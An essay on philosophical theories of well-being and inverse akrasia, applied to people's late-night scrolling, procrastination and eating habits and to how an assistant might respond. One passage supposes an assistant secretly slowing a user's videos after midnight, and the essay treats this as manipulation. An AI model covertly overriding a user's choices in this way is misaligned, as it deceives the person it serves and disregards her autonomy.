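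We can't tell from the three numbers what Ines would prefer in this sense, because each is about a single night. If she looks back over a winter of late nights and wishes she had spent it differently, that is a global preference for sleep as a general pattern. It doesn't determine whether she should stop this Tuesday, because she might be happiest with a life in which she is usually asleep by midnight but sometimes stays up later.

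Another reason to be suspicious of sums, given in *Well-Being and Time*, is that the value of a period in someone's life depends on the order of its events as well as on how each moment goes. A late night might be one of the last before Ines gets the habit under control or one of the first in a long decline, and it could feel the same either way.

One objection to the global view is that things can go well or badly for people who never think about their lives as a whole, and for animals, which can't. A defender could ask what they would prefer if they did think about it, although that seems to make little sense for a dog. Heathwood reports another objection, from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who question whether a global preference should always prevail over a particular one. This worry applies to Ines, because people tend to think about their lives as a whole when they are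 calm and not very tempted, and they may then forget how much they enjoy things.

### Wanting not to want it

Another way to deal with the drug is to disregard desires that a person would prefer not to have. This idea draws on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work on free will, which describes an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to take it. This addict is *unwilling* because he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. He can say that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own," as Pomona College's teaching notes quote Frankfurt. Frankfurt contrasted him with a wanton, who may have the same conflict but doesn't care which desire prevails.

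Frankfurt was asking whether the unwilling addict's will is free, not what is good for her. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, she acts on one of her own desires whatever she does, but she does not have the will she wants. A theory of welfare based on this idea would add that a desire counts only if the person wants to have it. If Ines wants not to want the videos, the 6 no longer counts, so watching is worth −4 − 8 = −12 and sleeping is worth 12.

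It isn't clear that she wants that. "I want to be off my phone by midnight" expresses a desire about her phone, whereas "I wish I didn't always want one more" would express a desire about her desires. Plenty of people want to go to bed earlier and don't mind that they like videos. Daniel may hate missing deadlines without minding that he loves games.

Parfit thinks that ignoring unwanted desires has an absurd consequence. Someone in great pain desperately wants it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire, because on Parfit's view the experience would not be painful if they didn't want it to stop. If unwanted desires don't count, the pain is not bad for them. Heathwood points out that the argument relies on this view of pain. Someone who thinks that pain is simply a distinctive feeling could reject the argument. They would still have to explain how things can go well for people who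 never take any view of their own desires.

A milder rule gives unwanted desires less weight instead of none. This would not change the result for Ines, because sleeping already scores higher, but it would if she were going to regret the night only slightly. Suppose that Wednesday's wish has a strength of 1. Watching then comes to 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, and sleeping to −1. If the wish to watch counts for half because she disowns it, watching comes to −2 and sleeping to 2. One half is arbitrary, though, and nobody has a good way to choose a better fraction. It is also unclear why a desire should get more authority from being about another desire. For example, a colleague's sneer might be the only reason Ines wishes she didn't enjoy silly videos.

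### What a better-informed Ines would want

People often want things because they don't know enough about them. Heathwood describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Many philosophers therefore count only what a person would want if they were better informed. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner, 2016) describes two well-known versions of this view. Richard Brandt counted desires that would survive repeated exposure to the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Bruckner warns that Railton distinguished a person's good in this sense from their welfare, although other philosophers often use his account as a theory of welfare.

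A fully informed Ines would probably want the actual Ines to go to bed. She might not, since the actual Ines is missing very few facts and already knows from experience what tired Wednesdays are like. Full information would mostly add vividness, so that Wednesday morning would seem as real to her at 12:40 as the next video does. That is close to what Socrates thought she needed, but it could also give her a reason to stay up. If Ines is worried about a meeting on Wednesday, picturing it accurately might show her that she could manage on six hours' sleep.

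James Griffin objected that people may get nothing out of the things they would want if they knew more. He might love caviar if he had educated his palate, but giving him some now would not benefit him. Railton's version avoids this problem by appealing to what the informed person would want for the uninformed one, and an informed Griffin could see that the actual Griffin would hate caviar. But Heathwood points out that an informed self might despise the ordinary one and wish them ill. If the theory stipulates that the informed self wants what is good for the ordinary one, it is circular, because it was supposed to explain what is good for them.

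David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether a fully informed self makes sense as a standard. Sobel argued that someone ranking possible lives would have to know what each is like from the inside, and that some lives can't be appreciated by a person who knows too much about the others. Rosati argued that absorbing so much information could change a person so greatly that it would be unclear why the changed person's wishes should have authority over the original's. These objections are less serious when the choice is small. Ines is comparing two kinds of evening that she has had many times, so she could be quite well informed about them without becoming somebody else.

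Heathwood thinks the cherry pie case gives no reason to idealise desires. On his view, eating the pie is good for the man in itself but bad for him overall, because of the desires that his illness will frustrate. If he is right, adding up satisfied and frustrated desires over time already deals with most cases of ignorance, and nobody has to guess what an idealised Ines would think.

### Being drawn to something

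Heathwood proposed in 2019 that people use "want" in two senses, only one of which matters for welfare. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, in which Gosling has been working all morning and longs for a country walk when a depressed acquaintance sends a note asking him to visit. He goes with a sinking heart. Afterwards he could truthfully say that he had not wanted to go at all, but someone else could point out that he was free to take his walk, so he must have wanted the visit more.

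Heathwood thinks both are right. People want something in the *behavioural* sense when they are disposed to try to get it, and they always want in this sense what they voluntarily do. They want something in the sense of *genuine attraction* when they find it appealing and feel some enthusiasm for it. Gosling had no such feeling about the visit. On Heathwood's theory, people's lives go better only when they get what genuinely attracts them.

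He applies this to a smoker who gives up for a month, craving cigarettes almost constantly. In the behavioural sense, the smoker got what he most wanted all month, which was not to smoke. But the smoker would rightly call it a terrible month, because he was never attracted to not smoking and only thought it wise. In one variant, the smoker dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, so giving up does him no good.

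Heathwood's theory can favour either of Ines's options, depending on facts the three numbers don't capture. Her wish to sleep may be a real longing for bed, or only a dutiful belief that sensible people are asleep by now. Wednesday's wish could be dutiful too. She may be delighted by the videos, or she may be scrolling out of habit and feeling little. If merely behavioural desires are excluded from the sum, the results are as follows.

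| What genuinely attracts Ines | Watching | Sleeping | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The videos, sleep, and on Wednesday having slept | −6 | 6 | Sleeping |
| The videos, and on Wednesday having slept | −2 | 2 | Sleeping |
| The videos only | 6 | −6 | Watching |
| Sleep, and on Wednesday having slept, but not the videos | −12 | 12 | Sleeping |

In the third row, Ines says every week that she ought to get more sleep, but she never longs for it or feels bad about missing it, so her disavowal doesn't directly affect her welfare, however sincere it is. But Heathwood notes that feeling guilty about an act involves really wanting not to have done it, so if Ines lies awake feeling guilty, that counts against watching.

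The theory handles Parfit's drug example well. If the addict takes the daily dose without enthusiasm, fulfilling the desire does no good. If the dose really appeals to the addict and has no bad effects, Heathwood thinks the case resembles introducing someone to a new food or hobby, which does benefit them. On this theory, Ines's feed is good for her if the thirty clips delight her and have few bad effects, but worthless if she watches them in a daze.

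One objection concerns beings that have goals but never feel attracted to anything. If such a being plays chess to win, and wins, things may seem to have gone well for it. Heathwood replies that a being that didn't mind losing would get nothing out of winning, and that people who think otherwise are probably imagining someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings.

A more worrying problem in Ines's case is that people feel most strongly about what is close. Heathwood quotes David Hume's remark that the same good causes a "violent passion" when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. At 12:40 the video excites Ines and she feels little about Wednesday, so a theory based on attraction seems to favour the video for the same reason that people distrust their judgment late at night. Heathwood can answer that Ines's feelings on Wednesday count too, and that she won't feel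 calm about her headache while she has it. This answer works only if the sum covers both days. A rule that counted only what attracts her at the moment of choice would nearly always favour the video.

Bruckner proposes a test that would be easier to use. A desire counts only if the person could say what they see in the thing they want. A desire to watch the sunset counts if the person can say that the colours are gorgeous, but not if they can say only that they always watch it. If Ines were asked what she sees in a video, "This woman's impressions make me laugh" would suggest that it is doing her some good, and "I don't know, I just keep going" would suggest that it isn't. Bruckner designed the test for strange desires, such as wanting to count blades of grass, and nobody has shown that it works for tired people at night.

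### What she values

Valerie Tiberius's theory of value fulfilment is closely related to desire theories. She holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils their values over time, as long as those values suit the person and fit together. For Tiberius, a value is a fairly stable pattern in which someone wants a thing, has feelings about it and takes it to matter when they make plans, which makes it more than a strong desire. Heathwood notes that philosophers with similar theories, such as Jason Raibley and Dale Dorsey, are also keen to distinguish a person's values from their desires.

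The figures of 6, 4 and 8 therefore matter less than whether sleeping or watching serves something Ines values. If she cares about her work as a nurse and does it badly when she is tired, sleeping serves that value, while the next video may not serve any. If she and her sister send each other clips every night and laugh about them the next day, the late nights are part of a relationship she values, and the answer is less obvious.

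This theory explains why a craving a person disowns seems less important than a friendship, even when the craving is briefly stronger. It also discounts lip service. If Ruth says she cares about healthy eating but has no feelings about it and never plans around it, healthy eating is not yet one of her values. One objection is that an evening can be good for someone without serving anything they care about so deeply. Tiberius can reply that most people value enjoyment and rest. But if nearly every pleasant evening serves the value of enjoyment, the theory doesn't help much in choosing between Ines's two evenings.

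### What an assistant would have to know

The rules differ as much in the information they need as in their verdicts.

| What counts | What an assistant would have to know about Ines |
|---|---|
| Strongest present desire | What she chooses at 12:40 |
| All desires over time | How much she would mind on Wednesday, after watching and after sleeping |
| Global preferences | What she thinks of months of such evenings, taken together |
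| Wanted desires only | Whether she minds wanting the videos or only minds being tired |
| Informed desires | What she would want for herself if both nights were equally vivid to her |
| Genuine attraction | Whether the videos and the sleep appeal to her, or habit or duty is moving her |
| Values | What matters to her over the years, and whether late nights get in its way |

Her request for another video answers only the first of these questions, and her remark on Sunday doesn't fully answer any of the others. How much she will mind is the easiest to investigate, because an assistant could ask her at lunchtime on a few Wednesdays whether she is glad she stayed up. What she would want with full information is the hardest to check, because nobody can interview a fully informed Ines. A developer who relied on this standard could easily attribute their own opinions about bedtime to her.

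### The economists' version of the dispute

Economists also disagree about this, but they want a standard they can measure. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes two main approaches. The revealed preference approach assumes that people choose what they prefer and that getting it makes them better off, so their choices show what is good for them. On this approach, Ines's viewing is good for her because she chose it. The latent preference approach, which Fanciullo associates with Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, bases welfare on what people would choose if they were perfectly rational. It treats weakness of will as a mistake, along with false beliefs and miscalculations.

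For present bias, the second approach usually takes as its standard the long-run self, the person who makes plans before temptation arrives. In the beta-delta model, this means judging the night with beta set to 1. With the values used earlier, the extra hour then goes from a gain of 1.2 to a loss of 2.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this approach invents a rational agent inside each person. Economists who use it treat a person as an agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices, and they try to recover those preferences by removing the distortions. Infante and his colleagues argued that psychology gives no reason to expect consistent preferences underneath. Someone with perfect memory, attention and self-control could still want cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit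 is there, without making any error of reasoning. Ines might be like this. Even if her attention never lapsed, she might still want videos at midnight and wish at breakfast that she had slept, and there might be no fact about which she really prefers.

The charge is serious against anyone who infers from inconsistency alone that the midnight choice was the mistake. It is less damaging when the person calls that choice a mistake herself. If Ines tells a friend on Wednesday that she was an idiot to stay up, an economist who sides with the planner isn't inventing her point of view. Her complaint still doesn't show that this point of view is the correct measure of her welfare.

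Fanciullo thinks that both approaches conflate two kinds of preference. He adapts an example from Daniel Hausman, in which Jill drinks water with dinner although she would prefer wine, because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Following Heathwood, Fanciullo calls her preference for wine genuine and her preference for water, which she chose all things considered, behavioural. Choices always reveal behavioural preferences, but welfare is closely connected with genuine ones, so no single kind of preference can connect choice with welfare as economists hoped. He adds that satisfying the preferences of someone's perfectly rational self might leave the actual person indifferent, or even upset.

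Fanciullo thinks that asking people what they genuinely prefer is not very reliable, because they are often wrong about their own feelings, but that their choices are much worse evidence. He tentatively suggests that economists look instead at whether people have access to things that usually satisfy genuine preferences, such as health, work and hobbies, and leave it to people to make use of them. For an assistant, this might mean making it as easy for Ines to stop as to continue, without deciding which she should do.

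### What the versions agree on

On every version, what is good for Ines must be connected to something she wants or values, or would want if she knew more. So a developer's opinion that short videos are rubbish has no weight of its own, and neither does a general belief that people should be asleep by midnight.

These desire theories also make Ines's judgment against the habit decisive only if it comes with something else, such as a longing for bed, regret the next day, or a settled preference about how she lives. The second premise of the argument for interfering gives the judgment authority over the choice, so desire theories support that premise for only some of the people who disavow a habit.

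For some people, nearly all the versions give the same answer. Suppose that Ines barely enjoys the videos, hates wanting them, feels dreadful on Wednesday because of them, and can't do work she loves when she is tired. Sleep is then better for her on every version except the one that counts only what she chooses at 12:40. Suppose instead that the videos delight her, she hardly minds being tired, and she would be content to look back on a year of such evenings. Watching is then better for her on every version, whatever she said on Sunday.

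## What pleasure-based and objective-list theories say of the same habits

Hedonism, the pleasure-based view of welfare, holds that only Ines's pleasures and pains matter, so a hedonist doesn't need to decide which of her desires count. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defines pleasures as experiences that people find attractive, and pains as experiences that they find unpleasant, solely for what they are like to have.

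### Pleasure, tiredness and guilt

If the earlier values of 6 for the videos and −8 for the tiredness measure pleasure and pain, staying up leaves Ines worse off by 2. If she has Wednesday off and the tiredness is only −3, staying up leaves her better off by 3, and neither calculation includes what she said on Sunday.

A hedonist thinks Daniel's essay matters only through the feelings it causes. Hooker imagines an amateur sleuth who dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved the case she spent five years on. Hedonists hold that being wrong did not make her life worse. By the same reasoning, a poor essay that Daniel always believes is brilliant is as good for him as a brilliant one. But if he would worry about the essay all through the game and then have to write it at three in the morning, a hedonist would tell him to start now.

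In Ruth's case, guilt could decide which dinner is better. Suppose fried chicken gives her 5 units of pleasure but leaves her feeling heavy, which subtracts 1, while the dinner she would otherwise cook gives her 3. If she feels no guilt, the chicken is better by 4 to 3. If she feels guilt that subtracts another 2, the chicken's total falls to 2 and cooking is better. The food is the same in both cases, and she feels guilty only because she has disavowed it.

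A reminder that fails can then make things worse. Suppose Ruth would certainly order without one, and that a reminder raises her guilt from 2 to 3 if she orders anyway. If it persuades her to cook with probability *p*, her expected welfare is

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Without the reminder it is 2, so the reminder does her good only if it works more than half the time.

There is some evidence that guilt reduces this kind of pleasure. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave 205 adults beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. A later analysis of these data found that acting on a desire gave people much less momentary happiness when it conflicted with their goals. Guilt, pride and regret statistically accounted for most of the difference. That doesn't prove that guilt caused it, because the two kinds of desire may differ in other ways.

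In the same data, people also regretted resisting temptation. Their regret averaged 0.96 when they resisted, 0.87 when they gave in, and 0.17 when they acted on a desire that conflicted with nothing. *Repenting Hyperopia* reports that regret about choosing work over pleasure grows over time, because people's guilt about indulgence fades and they notice what they missed. So Ines may be glad on Wednesday that she slept but wish years later that she had had more fun.

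People also differ in how satisfied they are with resisting temptation or giving in. The University of Cologne's *Did you know that resisting temptations makes certain persons more satisfied* summarises 11 studies with more than 3,000 participants, in which this satisfaction depended heavily on "lay rationalism", roughly how far people rely on reason when they make decisions. An assistant that knew only the average effect of resisting could easily be wrong about how satisfied Ruth would be.

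For these reasons, a lapse does not necessarily make someone worse off. Lades and Delaney (2024), in *Self-control failures, as judged by themselves*, argue that justifying a policy by its effect on people's welfare requires showing that failures of self-control are harmful as well as common. They count a failure only when someone tries to resist a desire and acts on it anyway. To measure the immediate harm, they asked 248 people at a university to divide the previous day into episodes and rate how happy, stressed or annoyed they had felt in each. Ines could do the same for her evenings, though she would also need to rate the following day. If she found that she didn't enjoy the videos even while watching them, a hedonist would think she had nothing to lose by stopping.

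### What is on the lists

Philosophers have published many lists for objective-list theories, and three of them show how much the contents matter.

- Parfit suggests moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. He offers these as things a list might include.
- John Finnis, whose account Tollefsen (2020) examines in *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights*, lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion.
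- Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

Objective-list theories do not always favour the resolution over the habit, because their lists can include pleasure. Fletcher's does, and so does Hooker's, which consists of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Hooker imagines giving a man called Ajay a drink to savour each night before bed, and thinks this makes his life go slightly better although it serves none of his goals. Ines's videos could do the same for her. Hooker also classes sleep with money and medicine, as good only for what it leads to. If so, going to bed benefits Ines only by giving her a better Wednesday.

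Other philosophers give idle pleasures less weight. Joseph Raz, whom Hooker quotes, thinks that enjoying the sun on a beach adds to someone's well-being only if it fits in with what they care about and do. *The Desirability of the Good* (2025) expresses doubt that pleasure belongs on the list, because it rarely provides lasting satisfaction, and includes health instead. Ruth's home-cooked dinner has a small advantage over the chicken on that list because it counts health in itself, whereas on Hooker's list her health matters only through its effects.

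Daniel's game does well on Finnis's original list because it is play and he plays with friends. Finnis described play as a performance that people enjoy for its own sake and that needs no further point. In 2011 he revised this good to "excellence-in-performance, for its own sake", whether in work or in play. Tollefsen explains that work, unlike play, must also meet a need outside the performance, as a doctor's work does. But a doctor can also care about practising medicine well for its own sake. If Daniel cares about writing his essay well in the same way, it realises the same good as a game he plays well. If he pads it to 1,500 words just to pass, the game may realise more of that good.

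Lists that include achievement have a similar condition. Hooker follows Thomas Hurka in thinking that extended, difficult achievements are more significant than narrow, easy ones. An essay that takes Daniel a month of reading and changes how he thinks would qualify, but one he could write easily would add very little. A hard game he has been learning for a year might count for more than the easy essay, though the essay could still matter because he needs the degree. *The Desirability of the Good* accepts stamp collecting as an achievement but rejects counting blades of grass, so its test seems loose enough to include many games.

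### Weighing the goods

A list of goods doesn't include how much each one is worth, and Fletcher deliberately leaves this open. This may not matter for Ines. If staying up takes away more pleasure than it brings and also makes her worse at her work, sleeping is better in both respects and nobody has to compare pleasure with achievement. But if Daniel is choosing between an evening gaming with his friends and writing a good essay, he needs some way of comparing friendship with achievement.

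Some philosophers who follow Finnis think goods can't be objectively weighed against each other. *Ethics Without God?* quotes one of them, Robert George, who holds that basic values and particular instances of them cannot be "weighed and measured in accordance with an objective standard of comparison." He denies that this makes choice arbitrary, because respect for each good gives rise to principles that guide action. Even so, on this view a developer couldn't justify a delay by claiming that the essay contains more good than the game.

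Hooker thinks goods can be compared. He holds that each good has diminishing value within a life, so a person with many achievements and no friends gains more from one friendship than from one more achievement. The evening online might do Daniel more good if he has written essays every night for a month and seen nobody, while the essay might do him more good if he plays every night. Hooker also considers the possibility that no amount of passive pleasure is worth a significant amount of the other goods. That would count heavily against a winter of videos if Ines lost a friendship because of them, but it would have little bearing on one late night.

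### Goods that leave a person cold

The best-known objection to these theories is that something can't be good for a person who doesn't care about it at all. Railton called the opposite view "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". If Daniel finds his subject pointless, it sounds odd to insist that the essay is good for him anyway.

Fletcher replies that every good on his list involves caring about something. Friendship requires affection, and achieving something requires having aimed at it. This answers much of the objection, but it also limits how the list applies to Daniel. If he aims only to be rid of the essay, finishing it is hardly the kind of achievement that would be good for him.

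*The Desirability of the Good* finds a gap in Fletcher's reply. Wanting a friend to be happy is part of friendship, but a person can find themselves in a friendship without ever having wanted one. The paper proposes that real goods are ones that most reasonable people come to value once they have experienced them, even if they didn't want them beforehand. This is plausible for friendship and knowledge in general, but much less so for a particular essay on a particular day. The paper also accepts that some people may never come to value everything on the list.

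Hooker goes further and thinks that a relationship someone resented for years could still have been good for them, although their distress counts against it. Parfit suggests a compromise, on which it is best for people to have goods such as knowledge or love and to want them strongly, and neither part has much value without the other. On that view, Daniel benefits little from an essay he despises, and Ines benefits little from videos that delight her if nothing in them is worthwhile.

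A hedonist faces the same objection from the other direction. Fletcher gives the example of an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels some pleasure anyway, hedonism implies that it is good for him to that extent. Ruth's pleasure in the chicken likewise counts in full, however much she wishes she didn't feel it.

### The verdicts side by side

To compare the theories, suppose that Ines laughs at the videos for an hour, then has a headache through her shift and wishes she had slept. Daniel wants to write a demanding essay well, but his friends are online. If he plays, he will worry about the essay all evening and regret playing. Ruth loves the chicken, feels guilt worth only half a unit, and forgets it by Thursday.

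| Theory | Ines | Daniel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire theory: strongest present desire | Videos | Game | Chicken |
| Desire theory: all desires over time | Sleep | Essay | Chicken |
| Hedonism | Sleep | Essay | Chicken |
| Parfit's suggested list | Sleep, for the sake of her work | Essay | No clear answer |
| Finnis's list | No ranking, if the videos have aesthetic value | No ranking | Cooking, slightly, for her health |
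| Fletcher's list | Sleep | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

The theories differ least about Ines, because her late night deprives her of most of what any of them counts as good. They lead to opposite conclusions about Ruth. A hedonist would let her enjoy her dinner, while Finnis's list includes life and health but not pleasure.

Small changes to the facts would produce other conflicts. If Ines had Wednesday off, a hedonist would favour the videos, but they would still not count as good on Parfit's list unless they were beautiful or taught her something. If Daniel's essay were routine, writing it could still be more pleasant overall because of his worry, but he would have little reason on Finnis's list to prefer it to the game.

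### From what is good for Ines to what an assistant should do

Even where every theory agrees that Ines would be better off asleep, that doesn't mean her assistant should do anything about it. Calling her mother might also be good for her, but that gives the assistant no reason to withhold videos until she does. Fletcher says in a footnote that something being good for you doesn't mean that others may foist it on you. He adds that theories of well-being don't address what to do about people who don't want what is good for them.

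On an objective-list theory, how the assistant should respond depends largely on whether autonomy is one of the goods on the list, a limit on what others may do to promote those goods, or both.

Hooker treats autonomy as a good. On his account, a person's life contains autonomy to the extent that they have a variety of important options and their choices reflect value judgements they have thought about at least once. This can count for or against friction. If Ines watches at 12:40 while judging that she ought to stop, her choice doesn't reflect her judgement, and a delay that helped her stop could make her more autonomous. If she has decided that watching tonight is worth it, the same delay gets in the way of a choice that does reflect her judgement.

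A good can also be outweighed. Suppose that stopping is worth 2 to Ines, and that a delay she hasn't agreed to would make her stop but reduce her autonomy by an amount worth 0.5 to her. If autonomy is only a good, the delay leaves her better off by 1.5, which is a reason to impose it. If autonomy is a limit, the assistant would need her permission first, even if stopping were worth 20. If autonomy is both, the assistant would need her permission and would also have to check that the delay does her more good than harm, and drop it if she just waits and then watches for another hour.

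How a theory treats autonomy also affects whether the assistant may act in secret. Parfit includes being manipulated, deceived or deprived of liberty among the things that could be bad for people whether or not they mind. If the assistant secretly makes Ines's videos load slowly after midnight, an objective-list theory that includes these can count this as a harm to her, even if she never finds out and sleeps better. A hedonist can count it as a harm to her only if it affects how she feels. Otherwise, a hedonist who objects has to appeal to a limit on the assistant that isn't based on her welfare.

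*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, comes close to treating autonomy as a limit. It argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, but that users and communities should decide what flourishing means for them. It distinguishes between users authorising a system to help them align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals and having those goals defined or enforced for them.

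## When the disavowal, not the habit, is the mistake

When someone's choice conflicts with their own judgment, the judgment can be the mistake, though people usually assume it is the choice. If Ruth has talked herself into a pointless rule about weeknight dinners, she may be acting sensibly each time she breaks it, even though she feels she has failed. An assistant that helped her keep the rule at her request would make her life slightly worse.

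In their 1999 paper *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder called it inverse akrasia when someone acts against their best judgment and the act is better than the one they judged best. Arpaly told Marshall (*in praise of desire and some*) that the act must really be better, not just seem better to an observer.

### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly and Schroeder's main example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy running away from an abusive home, is travelling with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slavery is right and that anyone who helps Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters he can't do it. He tells them the man on his raft is white, and keeps them away by pretending the man is his father and has smallpox. Afterwards he feels that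 he has done wrong.

Arpaly and Schroeder think Huck deserves praise for his reasons as well as for the result. Driver (2003), in a review of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, explains that Huck responds to the right moral reasons although he can't recognise them as moral reasons.

Someone who does better by luck is in a different position from Huck. Llobera Trias (2017), in *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona*, imagines a person who decides to go to the gym, stays home out of laziness, and later learns that the changing-room roof fell in that evening. Staying home was better, but the laziness had nothing to do with the roof. If Huck is responding to a reason, he would have acted differently without that reason.

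On that one evening, luck helps a person as much as good sense does. The difference matters to an assistant because it has to decide what to do next time. The collapsed roof is no reason for an exercise app to stop sending reminders. But if Ruth's orders respond to something she overlooked when she made her rule, her next order may well be sensible too.

### From morality to prudence

Ines wrongs nobody by staying up, so cases about a person's own good are more relevant to her than Huck's. The blog post *acting rationally* (2019) describes one of Arpaly's, about a chemistry student called Emily. Emily thinks she should finish her PhD, but she has lost her motivation and is dissatisfied because her talents lie elsewhere and the programme doesn't suit her interests. These are good reasons to leave, but she never considers them when she thinks about what to do. One day she quits on impulse and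 thinks she is being irrational. She can explain why she left only years later, when she is in another job.

Another of Arpaly's examples is Sam, a college student who concludes that he should become a hermit. If nearly everything else he knows and wants counts against this, he would be more rational to give in and see his friends than to shut himself away. He would still be a little irrational, because he has reached a silly conclusion.

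Robert Audi and Alison McIntyre had each argued for something similar in 1990. Audi held that whether an action is rational depends on how well it fits the person's beliefs and desires as a whole, and that a particular judgment may reflect these poorly. In one of his cases, a parent thinks he ought to punish his child but doesn't, out of compassion. McIntyre argued that a desire that persists despite someone's judgment can be a sign that they overlooked something when they made that judgment.

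*acting rationally* reports Arpaly's view that people often act for a reason without knowing it, though this may seem impossible. A tennis player has no time to deliberate during a rally, yet spectators still call her shot brilliant. People also change their minds without deliberating, after long exposure to evidence. In a second version of Emily's story, it dawns on her at the end of her third year that she should leave.

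A different objection is that a person's best judgment is their best guess, and acting on it is rational even when it turns out wrong. A reader raised this in a comment on the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), using the example of backing an option with a 90% chance of winning. The blogger replied that someone who backs the favourite and loses has still read the evidence correctly. Sam has misread his evidence, because what he already knows and wants does not support living as a hermit.

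Arpaly does not advise anyone to act against their best judgment. Nobody could follow that advice, because anyone who decided it was best to act against their judgment would have changed their judgment. *Rational Akrasia* describes her theory as an account of rationality, not an instruction manual. But this limitation applies only to the person whose judgment it is. A friend could notice in Emily's second year that she was miserable only on laboratory days. An assistant deciding whether to help someone keep a resolution is in a position more like the friend's.

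### Doubts about inverse akrasia

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that Huck isn't akratic, because he has no view of what is best to act against. In a line Twain added to the episode for a reading tour in 1895, Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Tenenbaum also doubts that Huck acts against his own judgment. Since Huck chose the right action for good reasons, it isn't clear why we should insist that he still judged, all things considered, that he ought to turn Jim in.

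Holton accepts that people often do the right thing by acting against a mistaken belief about what is best. But he thinks people rarely do the right thing for the right reason without knowing it. People like to think well of themselves, so if they are acting for a good reason they usually find it.

If this holds for prudence too, Ines should be able to explain, at least vaguely, any good reason she has for staying up. If she never can, that counts somewhat against her having one. But the same wish to think well of themselves leads people to invent reasons. Holton notes that people who find themselves doing something they would have condemned often change their judgment to match. So an assistant would learn less than it might seem from a reason Ines gives at 12:40.

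Other philosophers hold that akrasia is always irrational, whatever the result. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, holds this view but tries to preserve what Arpaly gets right. He distinguishes two ways to state the requirement that people's intentions match their judgments:

- **Narrow:** if you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
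- **Wide:** rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow version, Ines's judgment that she ought to stop creates a requirement to stop. On the wide version, she must avoid judging that she ought to stop while not intending to stop. She can do that by putting the phone down or by giving up the judgment. John Broome, whose argument Hinchman develops, prefers the wide version because the narrow one might let people create an obligation to do something foolish just by judging that they ought to.

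Hinchman thinks that if someone's reluctance to act on a judgment gives them reasonable grounds to mistrust it, they can reason their way to abandoning it. Inconvenience alone is not enough, and forgetting the judgment or rebelling against it is not reasoning. On this view, Sam is irrational while he believes he should be a hermit but keeps seeing his friends, and he becomes rational again by giving up the belief.

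Arpaly and Hinchman disagree partly about which states to call rational, and an assistant has little need to settle that disagreement. Both allow that the judgment may be what ought to change. Hinchman's version is easier to act on because it identifies something Ines could do. If she has broken her midnight rule for a month, she could reconsider the rule as well as her behaviour. Tenenbaum, who also regards akrasia as irrational, gives an example of someone who does this well. A diner with anorexic tendencies has resolved to eat no more desserts, although they would do him no harm. When one arrives, he decides that he should enjoy himself more and eats it. Tenenbaum sees nothing weak-willed in revising a bad resolution this way.

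### What Ines, Daniel and Ruth might have overlooked

For Ines's scrolling to be a case of inverse akrasia, staying up would have to be better for her than going to bed, and she would have to be doing it because of whatever makes it better. A need to unwind might make it better. Suppose she scrolls past midnight after nine out of ten bad shifts at the hospital but only two out of ten quiet ones. We would expect that pattern if she were responding to the need. If she scrolls past midnight after eight out of ten of each, the need to unwind probably isn't what keeps her up.

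But the first pattern fits a lapse equally well, because bad shifts also leave her tired and less able to stop. The following day is more informative. If, after a bad shift, Ines sleeps and feels better when she watches an hour of videos than when she goes straight to bed, the videos help her in a way she ignored when she chose midnight. The man with insomnia in Zheng and Choe's study may have been in this position. If she feels worse, she needed sleep, and she was right on Sunday.

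Daniel may be avoiding his essay because it isn't worth writing. If so, he should have less trouble starting work that is equally hard but more useful. If he avoids everything with a deadline, he is more likely to be avoiding boredom or the fear of doing badly. Emily dealt with her reasons for quitting by quitting, but Daniel is still on his course and will have to hand something in. Even if the essay is worthless in itself, it might be better to write a short one quickly or switch courses, and neither requires playing a game tonight. For this to be inverse akrasia, playing tonight would have to be better than writing tonight, even with the penalty for lateness.

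Ruth's mistake might be guilt she has picked up from diet culture. Twain describes this kind of guilt well. In passages that Holton quotes, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week whether he gave Jim up or not. Holton takes Twain to mean that people judge their conduct by whatever moral rules they have absorbed, including false and inconsistent ones. If Ruth feels guilty both when she orders chicken and when she turns down a takeaway her flatmate wants to share, her guilt is a poor guide to which dinner is better.

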